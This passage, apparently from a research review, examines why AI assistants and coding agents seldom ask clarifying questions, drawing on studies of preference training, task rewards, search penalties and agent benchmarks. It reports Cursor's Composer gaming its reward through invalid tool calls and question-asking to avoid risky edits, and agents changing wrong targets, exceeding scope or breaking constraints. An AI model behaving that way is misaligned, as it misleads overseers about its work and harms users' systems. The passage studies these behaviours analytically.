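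The researchers took 100 conversations from each of three collections, which covered emotional support, English lessons, and attempts to persuade someone to give to charity. For each message by the supporter, teacher or persuader, they had a model write its own version from the conversation up to that point. GPT-4 then labelled the grounding acts, such as follow-up questions and clarifications, in both versions. In emotional support, 27.9% of the human supporters' messages were follow-up questions, compared with 10.8% of GPT-3.5's. Clarifications made up 3.1% of the supporters' messages and none of GPT-3.5's. In the English lessons, the teachers and GPT-3.5 asked follow-up questions about equally often, but GPT-3.5 still clarified far less.

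These comparisons don't isolate the effect of training, so Shaikh and colleagues trained Mistral 7B, a small open model. They first trained it on example conversations and then applied DPO with the UltraFeedback labels. They saved ten versions of the model during each stage and ran the emotional-support test on each.

| Share of messages | After example conversations | After DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Follow-up questions | 20.0% (± 3.1) | 16.0% (± 2.7) |
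| Clarifications | 0.5% (± 0.5) | 0.9% (± 0.8) |
| Acknowledgements | 12.1% (± 3.4) | 19.1% (± 4.1) |

Follow-up questions fell by a fifth, but the margins of error overlap. Clarifications didn't fall, but they were too rare in both models for the difference to mean much. Acknowledgements rose.

The stronger result comes from Shaikh and colleagues' measure of how closely the timing of the model's grounding acts matched the human's, beyond what chance would produce. This agreement showed no trend while the model learned from example conversations, but it declined steadily during DPO. The correlation between training steps and agreement was −0.70 for follow-up questions and −0.78 for clarifications. I would put little weight on the second figure because it is based on a handful of messages.

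They found a similar pattern in Llama 7B models that other researchers had trained on human feedback. DPO lowered the frequency of grounding acts by 12.1% on average, and PPO, a reinforcement-learning method that uses a separate reward model, lowered it by 7.0%. Those averages combine questions with acknowledgements, so they don't show how much of the fall was in questions.

Later work has cited this study for a firmer claim than its numbers support. *STaR-GATE* (2024), for example, cites it to say that preference training can reduce a model's ability to ask follow-up questions. Shaikh and colleagues showed that two small models from 2023, playing a supportive listener, asked somewhat fewer questions after preference training and timed them less like a human would. Keeping a supportive conversation going is also a different task from finding out which customer records to delete.

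In a newer comparison, *AbstentionBench*, Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) place the main loss at an earlier stage. They tested models on questions that have no definite answer as they stand. They counted a reply as abstaining if it withheld a definite answer, whether by asking a question, pointing out what was missing or saying "I don't know". To track the effect of training, they used Tülu 3, an open model whose developers released a copy from each training stage.

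On most kinds of unanswerable question, the model abstained more often after training on the example conversations, and more often again after DPO. The exception was questions missing a needed fact, such as a mathematics problem without its numbers. On these, the model abstained less often than the untrained starting model, and the sharp drop came with the example conversations, before any preference training. Kirichenko and colleagues suggest that the examples contained too few incomplete problems. They found consistent results in a model almost nine times as large.

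This is evidence against blaming preference labels alone, though it isn't a direct test of clarifying questions. The score treats "I don't know" the same as a good question, so a model could have swapped one for the other without changing its score. The model that judged the replies agreed with human labels 88% of the time.

Preference training can also push a model towards asking. *It Depends* (2025), a study of requests in which a word such as "it" may refer to several things, used DPO on 1,338 replies plus 30 cases of plainly ambiguous requests. On a separate test set where direct answers were often appropriate, the trained model gave about as many correct replies as before, but it clarified and hedged much more in all five languages tested. The direction of the effect therefore depends on which replies are labelled as better, because neither the Bradley–Terry formula nor the drift penalty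 inherently favours answers.

### Other explanations

The most serious rival explanation is that the model learns to ask rarely from the example conversations it is trained on before preference training. In UltraChat, the collection that Shaikh and colleagues used for this stage, the assistant asked a question of any kind in only 11.8% of the samples. If the model rarely asks when preference training begins, annotators will see few questions to compare. A model that starts out asking 1% of the time can continue to ask rarely even if the reward doesn't favour answers over questions.

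*Clarification Is Not Enough* (2026) trained Llama and Qwen models on conversations that included clarifying questions, and the models quickly learned when to ask, with little harm to turns that called for a direct answer. *When to Ask, When to Answer* (2026) trained a model on examples from a questioner that knew exactly which requests were ambiguous. The model then asked in every ambiguous test case and in no clear one, and in 98% of cases it stopped after the right number of questions. Good examples were enough to teach asking in both studies, but the tasks were narrow and close to the training examples. It is therefore plausible, but not established, that poor examples are why current assistants ask so little.

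A model may also fail to ask because it hasn't recognised that information is missing. This probably isn't the whole explanation, since Su and Cardie found that most models recognise ambiguous questions far more often than they ask about them. But it fits some models and some kinds of missing information better than others. In the same study, GPT-4 called only 15 to 27% of the ambiguous questions ambiguous, although it was right about 90% of the clear ones. When models did recognise an ambiguity, they attributed it to scope much less often than people did, and more often to two people or things sharing a name. Scope was the detail that the researchers studied by Wen and colleagues most often had to add to their queries, so models may be worst at recognising the omission that users make most often.

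Su and Cardie also gave the models Wikipedia passages along with the questions. The passages made answers more accurate but didn't help models recognise ambiguous questions, and clarifying questions, already rare, became rarer. A passage that contains one possible answer seems to act as a sign that the question has an answer. An agent that has just found an old clean-up script could be misled in the same way. Su and Cardie blame training rewards for the gap between recognising ambiguity and asking about it. They argue this in their discussion, but their experiments used finished models and don't test it.

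Developers can change how often a model asks questions or abstains without any training, by using the system prompt, which holds standing instructions placed before the conversation. Herlihy and colleagues got GPT-4 to ask for clarification more often with a short instruction to ask about at most three of the most relevant factors, and its subsequent recommendations suited simulated users better. Kirichenko and colleagues made models abstain more often by describing in the system prompt when they should do so.

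When Shaikh and colleagues told GPT-3.5 to clarify where necessary and to use follow-up questions, its follow-up questions rose from 10.8% of messages to 42.3%, about 1.5 times the human supporters' rate. It still agreed poorly with the supporters about when to ask. These instructions changed the frequency of questions far more than DPO did in Mistral, so a product's instructions could easily hide or reverse the effect of training.

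Instructions can't be the only reason assistants rarely ask clarifying questions. Herlihy and colleagues ran GPT-4 with its default system message on 600 real requests from OpenAssistant, a public collection of chats, and on artificial requests for films, gifts and plants. They judged that more than 23% of the real requests lacked something essential. GPT-4 asked and hedged more as requests became vaguer, but it mostly gave direct answers even to the vaguest ones.

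Annotators may also prefer an attempt for good reasons. Correcting a nearly right draft can take less time than answering a question, and the six annotators in the invented example lost nothing by the guess. In that case, the labels match what people want, at least on easy requests, and a model that learns from them is behaving as intended. The Chatbot Arena result is some evidence that people who vote on replies to their own prompts have no strong preference for or against questions. Asking users directly gives better evidence on this point than preference datasets, which rarely record the reason for a choice.

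The labelling argument explains how preference training could suppress questions, and two datasets lean slightly in that direction. The before-and-after comparisons are too weak to show that preference training is the main cause. Only one of them follows a model through every training stage, and for problems with a missing fact, it suggests that the cause is training on example conversations.

### An experiment that would separate the explanations

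The studies above each vary one thing, but they use different models and measures. A single experiment could start from one pretrained model and two sets of example conversations with identical requests. The assistant would answer the vague requests at once in one set and ask about them first in the other.

Each of the two resulting models would then go through preference training twice, with the same annotators comparing the same pairs of replies both times. Each annotator would have a written goal, such as "you want duplicates merged", so that the researchers know which interpretation of the request is right for that annotator. In one round, annotators would judge only the next reply, while in the other they would answer the clarifying question and see the finished work before judging.

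After every stage, the researchers would measure how often the model recognises a vague request when told to judge it, and how often it asks, on both vague and complete requests. They would run the tests with no system prompt and then repeat them with the one from a real product. The explanations predict different results:

| Explanation | Expected result on vague requests |
|---|---|
| Single-reply labels | The clarification rate falls after training on single-reply marks but much less after training on marks for the whole conversation |
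| Few questions in the examples | The rate is already low before preference training, but only in the model trained on immediate answers |
| Failure to notice | Recognition is low wherever the rate is low, and the model asks about most of the gaps it recognises |
| System prompt | The rate is adequate without the product's prompt and drops when the prompt is added |
| A real preference for an attempt | Both kinds of marks lower the rate by about the same amount |

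Several of these could be true at once, so the design pairs each set of examples with each kind of label. Zhang and colleagues have carried out part of it. They trained the same base models on both kinds of label and got better answers from whole-conversation labels, but their annotators were simulated. A simulated annotator that checks only whether the final answer is right doesn't measure whether people would have preferred an attempt at an answer to a clarifying question.

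Researchers could remove much of the uncertainty without training any assistant. They could show annotators a question and an answer, record their choice, let the conversation run to its end, and ask them to choose again. In the invented example, two of ten would switch to the question, which would show how much error single-reply labelling introduces. Six would stay with the answer because they really prefer it. The researchers could also have existing reward models score the same pairs, with separate results for vague and complete requests. If a reward model lowers the scores of questions equally for both kinds of request, it has learned to penalise questions in general, regardless of what the annotators meant.

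## How do rewards for finished tasks change what agents ask and check?

In preference training, annotators judge replies, but in the reinforcement learning that usually follows, a program scores the finished work. *Long-Horizon RL Needs Muon* (2026), a paper on training coding agents, uses a common version of this reward. The agent gets 1 if its final change to the code passes every test and 0 if it fails any. Some tests check that the agent fixed the reported problem, and the rest check that it broke nothing that worked before. Cursor, which makes a code editor, also uses tests to train its Composer models. In one kind of task, an agent deletes a feature from a working program, and the model has to write the feature again so that its tests pass.

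### Training with nobody to ask

Suppose the training environment contains files, tools and tests but no user. If an agent's best guess passes the tests with probability p, guessing earns an average reward of p, while ending the run with a question earns 0. Guessing is therefore better even when p is only 1%. In the terms used earlier for the value of a question, the loss from wrong work (L) and the chance of a usable answer (k) are both zero, so asking is never worthwhile.

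Some harnesses let the agent ask a question, get no reply and carry on. Asking then does little harm, but the agent still has to guess, and any penalty for extra turns means it earns less reward by asking first than by guessing at once.

Training on many tasks of this kind also teaches the agent which interpretation the test writers usually intended. If the tests for "clean up" nearly always check for duplicates, the agent learns to merge duplicates, and p rises during training. This helps with real users only if they mean the same thing as the test writers.

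Most of the search and stopping experiments below use GRPO, in which the model attempts the same task several times. Training then makes attempts that score above the group's average more likely and those that score below it less likely. Suppose a model attempts a vague task eight times. It guesses in seven attempts, two of which pass, and in the other it asks a sensible question that nobody answers. If a pass scores 1 and anything else scores 0, the average is 0.25. The question scored 0, so training discourages it as much as each of the five wrong guesses.

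A simulated user who answers would remove this problem, but only if the model sometimes asks. In the invented example of preference training, a drift penalty of 0.2 left a model asking 0.02% of the time. At that rate, only about one in 625 groups of eight attempts contains a question. Reinforcement learning can strengthen only what the model already tries, so the other 624 groups provide no evidence about how much reward a question brings. Developers can address this by first training the model on example conversations that contain questions, or by rewarding the questions themselves.

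Even if every training task leaves nothing to ask about, the model still gets thousands of rounds of practice at acting without asking.

Unlike asking questions, reading files and checking work can raise an agent's score even when nobody is there to reply. *LEGO-RL* (2026) compares 420 runs from the start of a coding agent's training with 420 from the end. The average number of files the agent opened before its first edit rose from 3.45 to 6.92. The share of runs in which it read back a file it had edited rose from 73.6% to 98.1%, and the share in which it ran the test suite rose from 85.0% to 93.6%. The agent still reproduced the reported failure before editing in only 11.2% of runs, up from 6.7%.

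*CodeMidas* (2026) found a similar increase in reading and checking. When the same model attempted the same task several times, the attempts in which it wrote and ran its own checks passed 4.2 percentage points more often than the others. Attempts that were going well may have reached the checking stage more often, so the checks didn't necessarily cause the difference. Training lengthened runs that repaired a reported fault from 37 turns to 50, but shortened runs that built a whole program from 155 to 123.

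A reward for finished work can make an agent more thorough without giving it a reason to ask questions. The agent learns to search its environment, so it may well learn to find an old script that shows what "clean up" means. When only the sales director knows what it means, the agent learns to guess instead of asking.

### Right-or-wrong grading

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) make a closely related argument in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* about the benchmarks that developers try to do well on. A student who gets no marks for leaving an exam question blank should guess to get the highest mark. Similarly, if every right answer scores 1 and everything else scores 0, then "I don't know" always scores 0, while some answer has at least a small chance of scoring 1. To maximize its expected score, a model should therefore never abstain, whatever it believes about the answer.

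Kalai and colleagues count requests for clarification among the responses that get no credit. They found that nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined grade this way, including SWE-bench, where a coding agent's change has to pass tests. They conclude that adding a few tests for honesty won't help much while the main benchmarks still reward guessing.

Their remedy is to penalise wrong answers and to state the penalty in the instructions. The instructions name a confidence level t. A right answer scores 1, "I don't know" scores 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1−t). Guessing then earns

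p − (1−p) × t/(1−t)

on average, which is above zero exactly when p is greater than t. With t at 50%, a wrong answer loses 1 point. With t at 90%, it loses 9.

This would give a model a reason to stop guessing, but it's an incomplete guide to clarifying questions. In Kalai and colleagues' framework, abstaining ends the exchange, while a question is valuable because of what the user says next. Scoring every abstention at 0 also gives a precise question about duplicates the same credit as "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues also note that their definition of an error leaves out misunderstandings, which clarifying questions are supposed to prevent. If someone asks about phones and means landlines, an accurate answer about mobile phones doesn't count as an error, because nothing in the request shows that it is wrong.

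### When Composer asked to avoid editing

Cursor had the opposite problem, a model that asked too many questions because asking was safe. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe how the company trains Composer on its users' reactions. Coding agents usually learn in simulated environments, and the user is the hardest part to simulate. Cursor instead releases a version of the model, collects billions of tokens of real use, turns users' reactions into rewards and updates the model. It then runs its own tests to check that the new version hasn't got worse at anything, and releases it. The cycle takes about five hours.

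Cursor's model Composer learned two ways to avoid a bad score during training. One was to make invalid tool calls, such as malformed commands to read a file, on tasks it was likely to fail. Cursor originally discarded examples with invalid calls, so those tasks didn't count against the model. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid calls as failures.

Composer also learned to put off risky edits by asking for clarification. Part of its reward came from the edits it made, and code it hadn't written couldn't lower its score. Jackson and colleagues want the model to ask when a request is ambiguous. But because of what they call a quirk in the reward function, the incentive to hold back never reversed, and without a correction "editing rates decrease precipitously". They noticed the fall in their monitoring and changed the reward, which stabilised the edit rate.

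A hypothetical reward shows how this can happen. An edit scores +1 if the user keeps it and −1 if the user rejects it, while a question scores 0. If the user keeps the edit with probability p, editing earns 2p − 1 on average, so asking scores better whenever p is below 50%. This is the scheme Kalai and colleagues propose, with the confidence threshold t set to 50%. It discourages guessing on an exam, but in a code editor it lets the model avoid every difficult job without penalty by asking a question.

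The obvious fix is to penalize questions. If each one subtracts 0.4 from the reward, editing is better when 2p − 1 is above −0.4, or when p is above 30%. The model asks less often, but it still doesn't ask about the right things. It edits without asking when a request is vague, even if an answer would raise the edit's chance of being kept from 60% to 95%. It asks when the request is clear but the bug is so hard that the chance is 20% with or without an answer.

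| Case | Edit now | Ask, scored on this turn only | Ask, with the later edit included |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vague request | 0.2 | −0.4 | 0.5 |
| Clear request, hard bug | −0.6 | −0.4 | −1.0 |

A model rewarded only for the current turn wrongly edits on the vague request and asks about the clear one. It gets both right when the reward also includes the edit that follows the user's answer. With the current-turn reward, changing the penalty for asking moves the threshold at which the model asks, but no fixed penalty can separate the two cases, because that reward doesn't measure whether the answer would help.

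With this invented reward, the model would keep editing whenever success was more likely than not. Composer's falling edit rate could mean that the penalty for a rejected edit was larger than the reward for a kept one. With a penalty of 3, for example, the model would edit only when the chance of success was above 75%. The falling rate could also mean that the model couldn't tell risky edits from safe ones and made fewer of both. The whole account comes from Cursor, which hasn't published the reward function or the change it made, so outsiders can't tell which explanation is right.

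Jackson and colleagues report an A/B test of real-time training on Composer 1.5 among users of Auto, the setting in which Cursor chooses the model. The share of edits that stayed in the code rose by 2.28%, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%, and latency fell by 10.3%. They give no sample sizes or margins of error, and the test covers the training as a whole, so it doesn't show what the corrected reward contributed.

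A model that asked questions to avoid hard edits could improve on all three of these measures. It would make only the edits most likely to last, give users fewer bad edits to complain about, and reply quickly, since a question takes less time to write than a change to several files. To rule this out, a developer also has to watch the edit rate, which is how Cursor caught the problem.

Jackson and colleagues expect users to give Composer longer jobs and return only every few hours. Feedback would then be less frequent, but it would be on a complete outcome instead of a single edit. If Cursor credits that outcome to everything the model did to reach it, including asking questions, the reward would be more like the one in the last column of the table.

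### Penalties for searching and length

Extra searches, turns and tokens cost money and keep the user waiting, so developers often reduce the reward when an agent uses them. The agent may then skip work it needed to do. Most experiments on these penalties use search agents, which look for facts on the web or in a document collection.

Without a penalty for searching, search agents search more than they need to. Tang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *SAAS*, rewarded a model only for correct answers. Within 50 training steps, it had almost stopped answering from memory, even when it knew the answer. Later in training, about half of its searches came after it had already found enough evidence.

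A fixed penalty for searching instead made the model search too little. The number of searches fell sharply, accuracy dropped below that of the model trained without a penalty, and performance collapsed at around step 250. The model also needed to search less as it learned. It could answer 12.7% of the questions without searching at step 100 and 24.3% by step 300, so a penalty that suits the model at one point in training is wrong for it later.

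Tang and colleagues replaced the fixed penalty with one that depends on the question. During training, the model attempts each question both with and without search. If it can reliably answer without searching, every search is penalized. If it needs to search, only searches beyond the fewest used in any correct attempt are penalized. For example, if the fewest was two, a correct attempt with five searches is penalized for three. Wrong answers never incur the penalty, and it starts only once accuracy has stopped improving.

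With a small Qwen model, this method answered 45.8% of questions correctly with 1.13 searches per question, compared with 43.6% and 1.89 for the most accurate competing method. When Tang and colleagues applied the penalties from the beginning of training, searches fell to 0.95 but accuracy fell to 40.9%. *SAKE* (2026) also found that introducing a search penalty too early suppressed exploration the model needed. The gain in accuracy didn't carry over to a larger Qwen model, which answered 48.7% correctly with 0.97 searches, compared with 49.8% and 2.19 for the competing method, though that is still a good exchange if searches are expensive.

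In *CRISP*, Mo, Yan and colleagues (2026) come closest to measuring how a penalty affects the information an agent gathers. They trained the same model separately with three rewards. The first was based only on correct answers. The second, OTC-GRPO, also reduced the reward for each tool call. The third, their own method, CRISP, reduced it only for steps that contributed no evidence to the answer. They tested the models on BrowseComp, which asks for facts that are hard to find on the web, and HLE-Verified, a set of difficult questions from many subjects.

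| Reward | BrowseComp: correct | BrowseComp: turns | HLE-Verified: correct | HLE-Verified: turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers only | 36.2% | 31.0 | 33.0% | 9.9 |
| Penalty on every tool use | 29.4% | 21.2 | 31.9% | 4.6 |
| Penalty on redundant steps (CRISP) | 35.7% | 26.3 | 33.4% | 6.6 |

To decide which steps were redundant, a large model started from the final answer and worked backwards, asking whether each step had supplied evidence that later steps didn't already contain. A smaller model then learned to do this in one pass. A correct answer earns 1 plus a bonus of up to 0.1, given by

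0.1 × K / (K + 0.7T)

where K is the number of steps that supplied evidence and T is the number that didn't. An agent that takes three steps, two of them useful, scores 1.074, compared with 1.1 if all three were useful. A wrong answer scores 0 however short the search was, so the agent gains nothing by stopping early and guessing.

Among correctly answered BrowseComp questions, the share of steps that supplied evidence rose from 34% with the plain reward to 41% with CRISP. The agent ran fewer searches but opened more of the pages it found. The penalty on every tool use lowered accuracy on BrowseComp by 6.8 points. That is only about 18 answers in a test set of about 260 questions, but the drop is consistent with what Tang and colleagues found.

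Mo and colleagues also varied the weight on redundant steps, which is 0.7 in the formula. On HLE-Verified, raising it to 1.0 reduced the average from 6.6 turns to 6.2 and accuracy from 33.4% to 32.2%. Lowering it to 0.5 raised the average to 9.2 turns and reduced accuracy to 31.5%. With about 440 questions, these accuracy differences could easily be noise, so the results don't establish a best weight.

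CRISP's definition of a useful step excludes searches that only rule something out, which would be a problem for an agent that can also ask the user. Suppose the assistant with the customer table searches the sales folder and finds no note about inactive customers. CRISP would treat that search as redundant, although it is how the assistant learns that it needs to ask. A test run that finds no fault also supplies no new evidence for the answer, but it gives the user a good reason to trust the work.

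Several other designs also avoid penalising attempts that may have needed the extra effort. *Beyond the Verdict* (2026) trains a model to judge code by investigating it over several turns. A penalty that applied throughout training cut the median from 10 turns to 7 and lowered the model's "hack success" rate from 62.3% to 59.1%. The paper's alternative penalises a long attempt only if it scored at least 0.9 and at least a quarter of the attempts at the same problem shared the top score. It therefore doesn't penalise long attempts that fail or rare successes on hard problems. *DR-MMSearchAgent* (2026) goes further. Its reward favours fewer tool calls when the answer is right and more when it is wrong.

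*ASTRA* (2026) shows that the form of the reward can strongly affect how long an agent works. When the reward depended only on how much of the task the agent completed, the agent made more and more tool calls until training collapsed. When the reward depended only on the share of its calls that were useful, it soon made very few. A reward that combined the two kept the length of the work stable.

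The agents in the experiments by Tang and Mo and their colleagues couldn't ask a person anything, so the results apply to clarifying questions only by analogy. The analogy is close when a penalty counts turns, because a question and its answer take up a turn, as a search does. It could be much weaker when a penalty counts elapsed time, because a search takes seconds and a user may take an hour to answer. Unless the penalty excludes time spent waiting for the user, one large enough to discourage a wasteful search could rule out almost any question.

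Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) gives a penalty of this broader kind. It adds up the tokens, tool calls and turns in a run, each with its own weight, and calls the total x. The penalty is

((1 + kx)^(1−q) − 1) / (k(1−q))

where k and q set the shape of the curve. With k at 1 and q at 0.5, it becomes 2(√(1+x) − 1). The first 3 units of effort then cost 2 points, while going from 8 units to 15 also costs 2. The aim is to make the model quick on easy requests and let it think for longer on hard ones. One result was that the model learned to make several tool calls at once, which lets it read as many files in fewer turns.

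This penalty depends on how much work the agent does, so a question reduces the reward more in a short task than in a long one. That makes sense when short tasks are easy to redo. But deleting the inactive customers might take a single command, and if there is no backup, a question matters most there. The penalty doesn't account for how much harm a mistake would cause, which determines the value of a question.

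Agents may not learn good judgement even when the penalty is sensible. In *Calibrate-Then-Act* (2026), an agent has to load a data file without knowing its exact format. It can check the format first or run its code straight away. Each check and each run multiplies the final reward by a discount. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a check multiplies it by 0.9 and a run by 0.7, and that either a check or a failed run reveals the right format. Checking first earns 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.63. Running at once earns 0.7 if the guess is right and 0.49 if the agent has to run again, so checking is better when the guess is less than 67% likely to be right. The file's name gives clues to that likelihood. Even in this simple setting, the agents failed to learn the best policy through reinforcement learning.

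### Learning when to stop asking

*CaRT* (Liu, Qu and colleagues, 2025) trains a model directly to recognise when it knows enough. Liu and colleagues used conversations in which one model plays a doctor and another plays a patient. After every answer, a separate model tried 50 times to name the disease from the conversation so far, and the share of correct diagnoses measured how much the doctor had learned. In some conversations, a single answer raised that share by at least 50 percentage points, and they labelled that point as the right place to stop.

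They then copied each conversation, replaced the last question with one whose answer left the diagnosis correct less than 30% of the time, and labelled the copy "continue". The two versions are the same length and differ only in the last question and answer, so the model has to learn from what the patient said. GPT-4o wrote a short reason for each decision, and they trained the model on these reasons too.

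When trained on ordinary conversations without these pairs, the model became more likely to stop asking questions as the conversation got longer, whatever the patient had said. After training on the pairs, it tended to stop just after the answer that settled the diagnosis. CaRT also led to more correct diagnoses than stopping every conversation after a fixed number of questions, when both asked the same number on average. The advantage was smaller on skin diseases, which weren't the focus of its training, but the untrained model and the one trained on ordinary conversations did worse there than stopping after a fixed number of questions.

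Liu and colleagues also tried reinforcement learning on top of this, with a reward of +1 for each correct decision to stop or continue and −1 for each wrong one. The model performed well but tended towards longer conversations, possibly because about four in five training examples called for another question. A model that always continued would earn an average reward of about 0.6.

The same idea could help an assistant that has asked about duplicates decide whether to ask anything else. CaRT doesn't teach it what to ask, though, because a separate model chose all the questions. The patients also answered every question, up to 20 of them, and few people would answer that many about a customer table.

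## How often do current assistants ask?

When researchers remove important information from a request, today's agents usually go ahead without asking for it. Averaged over all the kinds of missing information in a test, they ask in under 2% to nearly half of runs, depending on the model and the harness. For a single kind of missing information, the rate can exceed 60%. The evidence comes from three sets of tests and from Anthropic's records of how people use its coding agent, Claude Code.

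### Missing goals, context and constraints

Huang and colleagues wrote seven versions of each of their 48 tasks, which include setting directory permissions, transcribing audio and producing a sales report. One version is complete. The other six each leave one thing ambiguous or missing: the goal (what to produce), the context (which files, sources or tools to use) or the constraints (what the agent must leave alone). They ran five models in four harnesses, three times on every version, for 20,160 runs of up to five minutes each. The models were OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Luna, DeepSeek's V4 Pro and V4 Flash, and GLM-5.3.

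A program counted a run as successful only if the agent finished the task and kept to the constraints. It always judged runs against the complete version, so an agent could fail by breaking a rule it had never seen.

| Request | Asked | Finished | Succeeded | Estimated success with answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | – | 77.0% | 76.5% | – |
| Goal ambiguous | 13.2% | 25.9% | 25.0% | 31.6% |
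| Goal missing | 31.8% | 13.8% | 12.5% | 36.6% |
| Context ambiguous | 11.7% | 30.4% | 27.8% | 34.4% |
| Context missing | 15.6% | 21.0% | 19.4% | 29.1% |
| Constraints ambiguous | 5.8% | 72.3% | 33.7% | 36.8% |
| Constraints missing | 4.9% | 77.5% | 0.0% | 3.2% |

Agents asked most often when the goal was missing, but still in less than a third of runs. One of these requests names an input file and lists material to leave alone, but doesn't say what to do with the file. An agent that leaves such a task unfinished hasn't necessarily asked for clarification. GLM-5.3 in the Codex harness left the task unfinished, without breaking any constraint, in 112 of 141 runs with a missing goal, and it asked for clarification in 55 of those 112.

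Agents asked least when the request left out the constraints. They finished 77.5% of these tasks, slightly more than with complete requests, and broke the omitted constraints every time. A request without its constraints still looks complete, unlike one without a goal, which gives the agent no result to aim for.

The zero success rate partly reflects how the researchers wrote the requests. In a meeting-scheduling task, the complete request forbids the agent to open protected profiles and validation files. The version without constraints drops this rule and tells the agent to "use any readiness or validation material that appears useful", so an agent that opens those files is following its instructions. I give more weight to the ambiguous version, where an agent has some reason to ask because the request forbids clearly secret material but describes the protected files as part of submitting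 the work. Across the tasks with ambiguous constraints, agents asked in 5.8% of runs, and in 38.6% they finished the task while breaking a constraint.

### What answers might have recovered

Nobody replied to any of the agents' questions, so Huang and colleagues had to estimate what answers would have added. For each run, they calculated

estimated success = (1 − C) × J + C × F

where C is 1 if the agent asked and 0 if it didn't, J is 1 if the run succeeded and 0 if it failed, and F is the share of successful runs by the same model and harness on the complete version of the task. A run without a question keeps its result. A run with a question gets the result that the agent would typically have achieved with full information.

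When the goal was missing, agents asked questions in 31.8% of runs. Of those runs, 95.2% had failed, and the same agents succeeded 80.3% of the time on the complete versions of those tasks. Multiplying the three rates gives a gain of about 24 points, from 12.5% success to 36.6%. When constraints were missing, the few questions agents asked were also worth asking, but multiplying 4.9% of runs by a 64.8% success rate gives a gain of only 3.2 points. Agents asked in 37.0% of the recoverable failures when the goal was missing and in 4.2% when constraints were missing.

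The estimate favors asking because it assumes that the user supplies everything missing, that the agent uses the answer as well as if it had known it from the start, and that any constraint the agent broke before asking no longer counts against it. It also leaves out the user's effort. Only experiments in which a user replies can test these assumptions.

### Why a vague target prompts more questions than danger

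Ji and colleagues designed UnderSpecBench to measure the damage agents do when they guess. The test has 69 maintenance jobs for software systems, each based on a documented incident, a security flaw or the known behaviour of a tool. They worded each job in 32 ways, combining four levels of clarity about the action, four levels of clarity about the target and two levels of danger, for a total of 2,208 prompts.

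The agents ran commands without human approval. A program compared the system before and after each run. It recorded a wrong target if the agent changed something other than the intended object, and an out-of-scope action if the agent did more than the job required, for example by using too broad a deletion command. One run could count as both.

| Harness and model | Asked | Right action only | Wrong target | Out of scope |
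|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenCode, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 38.3% | 19.8% | 15.8% | 26.0% |
| Claude Code, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 44.5% | 21.4% | 13.1% | 24.9% |
| OpenCode, Codex-5.1-mini | 10.5% | 25.3% | 20.3% | 31.0% |
| Codex, Codex-5.1-mini | 31.8% | 15.5% | 24.3% | 31.4% |
| OpenCode, DeepSeek V4 | 1.7% | 36.8% | 31.8% | 44.4% |

DeepSeek V4 almost never asked. It did the right thing most often, so it would rank first on a score that counted only correct work, but it also did the most damage. When agents acted, they hit a wrong target or exceeded the scope in 55.8 to 67.8% of runs, depending on the model and harness. Across all runs, the range was 27.0 to 46.3%. The paper's abstract gives the higher range for all runs, but the detailed results show that it covers only runs in which the agent acted.

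Agents asked more often when the target was vaguer, but they still guessed a great deal. When they did act, they chose a wrong target in 9.6% of runs if the target was uniquely named and in 75.1% if the phrase fitted several candidates.

Making the intended action vaguer had a less consistent effect. Haiku 4.5 in Claude Code asked in 30.2% of runs at the clearest level, then 33.9%, 63.1% and 49.6% as the wording became vaguer. Making the job more dangerous raised its rate of asking only from 42.0% to 47.1%.

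Ji and colleagues attribute this to whether each kind of gap suggests a specific question. An agent that finds three old branches can ask which one to delete. If the intended action is extremely vague, the agent may have no specific question to ask, so it guesses or stops after making a plan. A warning that the system is shared means a mistake could do more harm, but it doesn't identify a missing fact. The explanation fits the pattern, but the researchers inferred it from the results and didn't test it separately.

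When an action is dangerous, the agent can ask for permission: "Other teams use this branch. Should I still delete it?" By the earlier rule for when to ask, a question is more valuable when a mistake would cause a larger loss, but only if the agent might be wrong. Danger should therefore matter most when the target is vague and hardly at all when the instruction names it exactly. The 42.0% and 47.1% figures average over both cases, so danger could have a larger effect on vague requests alone. But agents as a group also acted almost as often in dangerous settings as in safe ones, which makes a much larger effect less likely.

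### How much the harness matters

In Huang and colleagues' tests, the average clarification rate on incomplete requests was 8.5% in OpenClaw, 9.5% in NanoBot, 10.7% in Codex and 26.6% in NullClaw. The earlier finding that rates vary more between harnesses than between models depends on NullClaw, whose difference from the other three accounts for 98.9% of the variance between harnesses. Without NullClaw, rates vary more between models (standard deviation 2.7 points) than between harnesses (0.9 points). The finding is therefore weak evidence that harnesses generally matter more than models.

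DeepSeek V4 Pro asked more often in NullClaw than in OpenClaw (47.3% of runs versus 3.0%), but GPT-5.6 Sol asked less often (10.5% versus 19.4%). The harnesses also ran with different settings. NullClaw had its memory turned off and could run only permitted Python commands within the workspace, whereas Codex ran with its approval steps and sandbox bypassed. Huang and colleagues didn't change these settings one at a time, so their tests can't show which of them affected how often the models asked.

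Codex-5.1-mini asked about three times as often in the Codex harness as in OpenCode, but the share of runs with at least one wrong or excessive action was almost identical, at 32.6% in Codex and 32.2% in OpenCode. The extra questions therefore do not seem to have replaced bad guesses. Correct actions fell from 25.3% in OpenCode to 15.5% in Codex, and runs that stopped with a plan or dry run fell from 25.7% to 18.6%.

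The extra questions therefore didn't reduce the damage. The lost successes are partly a result of testing without a user, since some of those questions would have led to correct work if someone had replied. The continued damage is harder to explain this way, because asking a question instead of making a bad guess would have prevented it even without a reply.

### Research agents that answer a different question

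Agents that write research reports usually give no sign that a query is incomplete. Wen and colleagues tested three such agents on queries from ResearchQA, ScholarQA-Bench and DeepResearch Bench, which are sets of questions that need long answers. Two of the agents, DR Tulu and Tongyi DeepResearch, are fairly small models trained to write such reports. The third was OpenAI's general model GPT-5.4, running with DR Tulu's framework and tools.

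The researchers removed the scope, the precise terms or the stated preferences from each query, first separately and then all together. A language model sorted the responses into three groups: the agent asked, it stated an assumption and went on, or it showed no awareness of the gap. On a sample of 192 responses, the sorting agreed closely with human labels. Another model scored how well each report answered the original, complete query. These are the results for ResearchQA with all the details removed:

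| Agent | Asked | Stated an assumption | Showed no awareness | Score, complete query | Score, vague query |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DR Tulu | 0.2% | 12.6% | 87.2% | 0.79 | 0.29 |
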